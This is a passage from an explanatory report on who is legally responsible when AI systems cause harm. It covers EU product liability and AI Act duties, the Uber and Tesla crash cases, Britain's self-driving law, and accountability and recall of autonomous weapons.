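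Member states can also exclude the defence, within limits. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine states that have kept the defence in their laws or drafts, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft leaves it out.

### Which losses count, and where

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work, and loss of data that the owner does not use for work. The directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, and a company cannot limit its liability by contract. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires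 ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

Financial loss counts only if it follows from one of these kinds of damage. A pedestrian with a broken spine can claim lost wages, but someone whose AI agent buys the wrong shares has no claim under the directive. Such losses are likely to be common with AI agents, which mostly handle money, accounts and documents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which makes the customer bear its AI agent's losses. The directive also excludes privacy breaches and discrimination, although other laws may cover them.

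A directive takes effect through national law, and many states are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted their laws, twelve states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December. At least four of the 27 states have therefore adopted the rules. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the rules too.

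The delay matters because a directive binds states, and an injured person normally cannot enforce it directly against a company. Courts in a state that misses the deadline must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for its delay.

National versions also differ in detail. Reed Smith points out that wording proposed by Finland and Sweden might make it easier for claimants to show that their case is too difficult to prove. Denmark would let courts order companies to compile new documents from their records. Freeman and colleagues describe a Finnish draft that rules out both such orders and fines for refusing to disclose.

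The directive provides little basis for claims against a deployer that merely uses a robot, or against the robot's operator. Those claims depend on national law, usually negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

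Calls to revive it have grown. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps it left, after incidents in which AI agents caused harm, some during testing. Testing is a weakness in the Product Liability Directive because a manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it had neither sold the product nor put it into service. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split over new rules. A Green member said "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", rejecting the argument that liability holds back innovation.

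### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its professional activity. For high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, the Act divides the work as follows:

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
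| Before use | Assess risks, check training data, write instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| During use | Keep the logs it controls and monitor performance | Follow the instructions, check that the input data suits the purpose, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| When a serious risk appears | Correct, disable or recall the system and inform the authorities | Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities |

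A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

For example, an employer that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. This rule puts the duty on whoever created the new risk, but that may be a small firm that knows little about the underlying model.

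Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, the duties apply from August 2028. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system since 2 August 2026.

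The AI Act punishes breaches with fines but gives an injured person no right to compensation. It can still help them in court, because under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties, which also delays this help.

Companies also have to divide responsibility internally. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers allocate four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people assigned these tasks must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Otherwise, a company could name a risk owner who has no means of reducing the risk.

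Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its media and technology regulator published in January 2026, is also voluntary, but it deals specifically with AI agents. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to divide duties among managers, technical teams, users and outside suppliers. It does not determine who compensates a victim, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful company does. A company that ignored it might therefore find a negligence claim harder to defend against.

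### Who pays when one party cannot

Suppose a delivery robot leaves a pedestrian disabled, with losses of €1,000,000. A court finds the developer 50% at fault, the deployer 30% and a separate company that operates the robot 20%. The developer is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The victim collects €300,000 from the deployer and €200,000 from the operator, and loses the other half. Under joint and several liability, the victim may claim the whole sum from any liable party, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. The victim recovers everything, but the deployer and the operator have to divide the developer's unpaid €500,000 between them.

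If the solvent parties divide the missing share in proportion to their fault, each bears a fraction of the loss equal to its own percentage of fault divided by their combined percentage. The deployer bears 30/(30 + 20) of the loss, or €600,000, and the operator bears 20/(30 + 20), or €400,000. A legal system could instead make whichever party the victim chose to sue bear the missing share.

| Rule | Victim recovers | Deployer bears | Operator bears |
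|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €500,000 | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share spread in proportion | €1,000,000 | €600,000 | €400,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share stays with the deployer that the victim sued | €1,000,000 | €800,000 | €200,000 |

Someone has to bear the risk that the developer goes bankrupt, and joint and several liability puts it on the deployer and the operator rather than on the victim, who was not at fault. The deployer could have checked the developer's finances or demanded proof of insurance before buying the robots, which a pedestrian cannot do. The rule can seem harsh on the operator, who pays 40% of the loss for 20% of the fault and would owe everything if the deployer went bankrupt too. If the operator were the deployer's employee rather than a separate company, the deployer would usually end up paying the full €1,000,000.

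Liability rules vary by jurisdiction. Arizona, where the Tempe case arose, generally uses several liability, although an employer is still liable for its employee's share. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and several liability to pain and suffering.

Companies liable under the Product Liability Directive are jointly and severally liable. The directive also forbids courts to reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party contributed to the harm. If the developer in the example had made a defective robot, it would owe the victim the full €1,000,000, however careless the deployer and operator had been. The victim might recover little of that if the developer were bankrupt. The directive allows states to set up compensation schemes for cases where the liable companies are insolvent, but does not require them to.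 The deployer and operator would be outside the directive unless they also counted as manufacturers or suppliers, so the victim would have to prove fault against them under national law.

A company that has paid a victim can normally recover money from the other liable companies. To protect small software firms, the directive allows an exception. A small firm that supplies a software component can agree with the manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek repayment from it. The victim can still sue either of them. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this exception out, and that Germany considered its contract law sufficient.

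### Who should bear the cost

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose the developer could prevent a certain kind of collision with a €10,000 software change, while the deployer would have to spend €200,000 on extra staff. Making the developer liable gives it a financial reason to change the software. If the deployer were liable instead, it might secure the same change through a contract, but only if it knew about the option and could negotiate for it.

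The objection is that courts often cannot tell who could prevent a harm most cheaply. With AI agents, the developer knows how the model fails and the deployer knows which accounts the agent can reach, so the best precaution may need both of them. Calabresi answered that in unclear cases the cost should fall on the party best placed to find out who can prevent the harm and pay them to do it. That will often be the developer if the model is widely used, because the developer sees failures across many customers. But it may be the deployer when the danger comes from an unusual use, so always putting the cost on the developer would be a mistake.

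Another argument is that the business that profits should bear the cost. Starship earned money by sending its robot past the attendant in Tempe, who gained nothing from the robot that hit her. The European Parliament and Council rely on a related idea of fairness when they describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern production. Critics reply that the business will pass the cost on to customers through higher prices, and that liability may keep a useful product off the market even if it is safer than what it would replace. Higher prices are partly the purpose. If robot deliveries are cheap only because pedestrians bear the cost of accidents, customers will order too many of them. The worry about safer products is more serious, and the best response is to apply similar rules to the alternatives. If a robot's owner pays for every injury while a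 courier's employer pays only for those caused by carelessness, the law favours the courier even where the robot is safer.

Profit is also a poor basis for dividing liability among companies. A developer may be losing money while a deployer earns a small margin on each delivery, and neither figure shows who could have prevented the accident.

The third option is to make an insurer pay and let it recover the money from whoever was at fault. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 does this for self-driving cars. Victims get paid sooner, and they get paid even if the developer is bankrupt, as long as the policy covers the loss. The usual objection is that insured companies have less reason to be careful. Insurers can respond by charging companies with bad safety records more, making the company pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover robots without certain safeguards.

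This answer works only if insurers can estimate the risk. They have long records for cars but not for AI agents, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the kinds of loss the directive added, such as lost data and psychological injury. If private cover is unavailable, a state can create an industry fund or refuse to allow the activity until someone will insure it.

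The amount of insurance matters as much as the duty to carry it. Arizona's minimum of $100,000 per delivery robot would cover less than a tenth of the €1,000,000 loss in the example.

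## Who has been held responsible for automated vehicle crashes?

Road vehicles provide the best evidence of how these rules work in practice, because automated cars record what their software did, government investigators publish detailed reports, and a jury has divided blame between a driver and a manufacturer by percentage. The most closely studied crash also happened in Tempe, five and a half years before the delivery robot knocked down the parking attendant.

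### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

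The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
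| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It switches back to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, and the car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently |
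| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

Three of Uber's engineering decisions explain why the car never braked hard. First, whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been. Herzberg walked steadily towards the car's lane, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no recorded movement. Second, the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for people doing that.

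Second, Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when the software detected an emergency, it waited one second to check the danger or let the human take over. It did not tell the human that it was waiting. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely.

Third, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. But a British research centre repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either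 avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. The second employee had recorded problems on a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording easier and that using one employee per car let it put more cars on the road. In Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), former employees recall managers telling them to "crush miles". Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives to ask for a second person in every car and a much smaller fleet. Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor in its decision to remove the second employee.

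People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call automation complacency. Uber had evidence of this among its safety drivers. It filmed all of them, and although managers seldom watched the recordings, in less than a year they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

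Vasquez was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting, which was probably enough to avoid her or at least hit her more slowly.

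### Who was prosecuted

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that this ranking contradicts the NTSB's own analysis. He sees little sense in naming the driver as the main cause if 72 uneventful laps of the same route will make almost anyone lose concentration. His objection is good, but an attentive driver would still have had time to brake. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

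Maricopa County prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. The Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The case then went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

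In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so no court decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

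### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex machine fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what the machine did. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a tank that remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident and chosen to keep the reactor running.

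Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever he correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

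Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that they had received none. Blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had worked for months before the public heard of it. She expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

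The Uber crash met both conditions. Within days, long before the NTSB finished its investigation, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver, Vasquez, were possible. Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking and stopped assigning a second employee to the car. Vasquez had no say in either decision, and together they left her as the main safeguard.

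In other respects Vasquez does not fit Elish's idea. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on misleading instruments, whereas she had a clear view, a working brake and enough time, and was breaking a rule she knew about. Although she had limited control over the software, she had a great deal of control over whether she looked at the road, so convicting her did not mean blaming someone powerless. Elish's idea applies better to the overall result, in which several parties had contributed to the crash but only the one with the least influence over the test programme got a criminal record.

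On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the crash of Flight 447. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Both companies said they would appeal. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found careless errors but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The appeals ruling moved the blame from the pilots to the companies 17 years after the crash, and the fines are trivial for companies of that size. The word "solely" is also hard to reconcile with the French investigators' finding that the crew reacted wrongly. Juries in civil cases often divide fault between defendants by percentage, but a criminal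 court that convicts several defendants does not.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and maintains its distance from others, but the driver has to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

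McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and exaggerated what Autopilot could do. Tesla answered that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

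In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and valued the losses at $129 million. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla owed a third of the compensation rather than all of it. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. The division of responsibility did not reduce them.

| Item | Jury's figure | Tesla owes |
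|---|---|---|
| Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million (33%) |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

Punitive damages therefore make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. If Florida had used joint and several liability, Tesla might also have had to pay the full $129 million in compensation, minus whatever the claimants had recovered from McGee.

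Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). One of Tesla's objections was that the jury had heard Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot. Electrek (2026) considered that objection weak because Tesla had used those claims to sell the feature for years. It also reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, about a quarter of what it now owes.

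Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber and other business groups filed a brief on 9 July arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to fit features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court does not reverse it, the states want punitive damages limited to three times the compensation. This would help Tesla only if the court counted just Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation. The limit would then be about $128 million, reducing the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million in compensation is well above what the jury awarded.

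The Benavides verdict is weak evidence of how other juries would divide the blame. Jurors have no formula for turning facts into percentages of fault, and two Californian juries found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. Dozens of similar lawsuits are under way, but many may end without a jury assigning percentages. Within weeks of the verdict, Tesla settled two Californian cases on confidential terms. Settlements compensate families sooner, but they leave other drivers and manufacturers with little idea of who is responsible.

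McGee and Vasquez each stopped watching the road while software was driving, and someone died in each crash. A civil jury found the company behind the software one-third responsible for McGee's crash, but no jury considered the developer's responsibility for Vasquez's crash in Tempe. In US criminal cases, the defendants have usually been drivers. In 2022, California charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people. He received probation.

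### Naming the responsible party in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who is responsible before the car sets off. The government plans to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027. To count as self-driving under the Act, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching it. The government's safety principles have to aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Act then creates three roles:

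- The **authorised self-driving entity** is the company that answers for how the car drives, usually its manufacturer or the developer of its software. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. The regulator can fine it, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation.
- The **licensed operator** oversees journeys on which nobody in the car is expected to drive, such as robotaxi rides. It has to detect problems and respond to them.
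- The **user-in-charge** is the person in the car who could take the controls while it drives itself. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and for the driving once the car has asked them to take over and the time allowed has run out.

An injured person still claims from the car's insurer, under the 2018 Act described earlier.

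Germany has separate rules for cars with a driver and cars without one. Since 2017, a driver using an automated system has been allowed to look away from the road, but must stay alert enough to take over when the car signals them to or when something is obviously wrong. In Britain, the user-in-charge can generally wait for the signal. A 2021 German law allows driverless cars in approved areas. It requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the car remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but who does not have to watch it all the time. Under both sets of German rules, the car's registered keeper is liable for injuries without proof of fault, normally up to €10 million per accident, and must carry insurance.

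California has no comparable law on who pays, so injured people rely on negligence and product liability. Its vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. Even with that definition, police officers who saw an empty car break a traffic law had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026 they have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice is not a fine, but the state's motor vehicle department can consider it when reviewing the company's permit. The department can suspend a permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

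| | Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers if an authorised car runs a red light with nobody at the wheel? | The self-driving entity, to the regulator, and the licensed operator if its oversight failed | The keeper, manufacturer or technical supervisor, depending on whose duty was breached | The manufacturer, through a notice |
| Who compensates an injured pedestrian? | The insurer, which can then pursue others | The keeper and the keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | Whoever the pedestrian can prove was negligent or made a defective product |
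| Who oversees a car with no driver? | A licensed company | An individual who can deactivate it | The manufacturer, through a remote link |

Naming the responsible party in advance has benefits. An injured pedestrian in Britain or Germany can be compensated without proving a software defect. The police and the regulator know which company to contact. In Britain, the person in the driver's seat is also much less likely to become a moral crumple zone, because the Act puts responsibility for the driving on a company that can change the software.

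These rules would have done little for Vasquez or McGee, however. Uber's car was an unfinished prototype, and Autopilot requires a driver who pays attention, so neither would qualify as self-driving under the British Act, and both people would still count as drivers. The Act addresses part of the problem in the Tesla case by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. But driver assistance is far more common than authorised self-driving, and the older rules still apply to it.

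The British Act also leaves a gap in criminal responsibility. If an authorised car kills someone through driving that would send a human driver to prison, the user-in-charge is immune, and the company is not prosecuted for the driving instead. The company and its senior managers can be prosecuted for withholding safety information from the regulator or providing false safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt as a result. If everyone was honest and a software error still killed someone, there may be no crime. This may be fair, since perhaps nobody behaved badly, but the victim's family could see it as the retribution gap that Danaher described.

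The Act says that when the car hands back control, it must give its user enough time to take over and must deal safely with a user who does not respond. The time needed will depend on the conditions set for each type of car and on experiments with distracted drivers. If regulators allow too little time, a user who has been legally watching a film will become responsible for a dangerous situation before understanding what is happening.

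## Who answers for an autonomous weapon, and can it be called off?

A civilian's death in war doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, whereas after a road crash everyone agrees that the car should not have hit the victim. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill enemy fighters and tolerates some civilian deaths. It forbids attacks aimed at civilians, attacks that cannot distinguish them from fighters, and attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. Investigators therefore have to ask what people knew, intended and could have checked beforehand, but those who launch an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit.

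### Whom the law can hold responsible

A state answers for everything its armed forces do and owes compensation if they break the law. Nobody has to find a guilty individual, so it makes little difference whether a soldier or a computer chose the target. But this responsibility is hard to enforce. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with a highly automated air-defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Some families sued the United States and the companies that had helped build Aegis, but American courts dismissed the case. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. A state may also have broken no rule if its forces took every feasible precaution and the weapon still selected the wrong target.

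Commanders who order an unlawful attack are guilty of it themselves. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine, which punishes commanders for failing to control their troops. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors have to show that the commander:

- had effective control over the people who committed the crime
- knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to
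- failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to report it for prosecution.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could hold commanders responsible only if they had information that gave a warning, whereas the ICC's wording can also cover a commander who never asked for reports.

Command responsibility assumes that a human subordinate committed a crime. A weapon that picks the wrong target has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime for its commander to have prevented. The doctrine still applies when a soldier deliberately sends the weapon into a crowd and the commander lets it happen. A commander who launches a weapon after reading that it mistakes ambulances for army trucks may be directly guilty of an indiscriminate attack. Knowing only that AI makes mistakes in general is probably not enough to make the commander guilty. A commander's distance from the troops can also help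 the defence. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country.

Most war crimes require intent, which protects operators. Someone who sends a weapon after tanks does not intend to hit the refugee convoy that it attacks instead. Operators do have a duty under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. But an operator won't find this out if the weapon chooses its target after launch and sends back no picture.

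The law applies to designers mainly through the state. The same treaty requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all uses. This check works better for an artillery shell, which behaves the same way every time, than for a weapon that selects targets. The lawfulness of such a weapon depends on where soldiers use it and on software that may change after the review. Few states publish their reviews, and the treaty sets no penalty for a careless review. The United States has not joined the treaty, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. Its Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a military supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about.

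### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, turns some of these general duties into design requirements. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander might exercise judgment only once, by choosing where and for how long the weapon searches for targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version.

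The directive requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Under the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, people must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The directive's policy section does not specify how quickly they must be able to do so.

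People who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through this review, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it is.

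On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The government has a good reason for this rule, since troops could die if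 a supplier switched off their equipment in battle. But under it, a developer that discovers a dangerous fault has to persuade the military to act.

Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, read the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. However, its accountability clause makes commanders answerable for respecting civil liberties and does not specifically address a weapon that kills the wrong people.

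### The Patriot and the one-minute veto

The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system. Its crew can set it to fire only with human approval, or to fire automatically unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The Tornado's identification equipment did not respond to the battery's signal, probably because of a fault. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the jet changed course. But the crew believed that a missile was heading for them, and their training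 had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, has described how the crew saw signs of a ballistic missile that did not exist. They received an order to ready their launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had decided to shoot.

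A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that largely automatic operation was a poor match for this war. It suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. An operator looking at the same display would have little chance of telling which alarms were false.

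A veto is therefore of little use unless the operator has information that the computer lacks and enough time to act on it. Both crews formally controlled their weapons, but other people had decided how much to automate, what to teach the crews and how well to connect them to headquarters. Blaming the crews alone would make them "moral crumple zones", the term for people who are blamed when an automated system fails even though they had limited control over it.

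Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they target objects rather than people and defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt, but the directive's testing rules would still apply. In a June letter, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis.

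### When the recall signal does not arrive

Once a weapon is in flight, its operator usually has to call it off by radio. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. A signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it travels, so if the operator is 50 km from the weapon and the jammer is 5 km away, each watt from the jammer arrives 100 times stronger. To resist jamming, engineers can use antennas with narrower beams or radios that keep changing frequency. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect, but the cable limits their range and can snap.

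An enemy might also capture the link. Someone who steals the codes can send commands, and someone who records a genuine command can replay it unless the weapon checks when the operator sent it. Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, and an Iranian engineer said his side had cut its link and fed it false satellite-navigation signals. American officials blamed a malfunction. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the 2012 directive listed jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) among the causes of weapon failure. Stronger security makes a recall command harder to steal, but it can lock out the rightful operator if a code is lost or a radio is damaged.

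Designers therefore have to decide what the weapon does when it loses contact:

| Behaviour | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | A person has confirmed a fixed military target and impact is seconds away | Nobody can stop the weapon if civilians arrive or a ceasefire begins |
| Return, or circle until contact resumes | It has enough fuel and can navigate without satellite signals | The enemy can turn away every weapon with a jammer, and an armed weapon flies back towards friendly troops |
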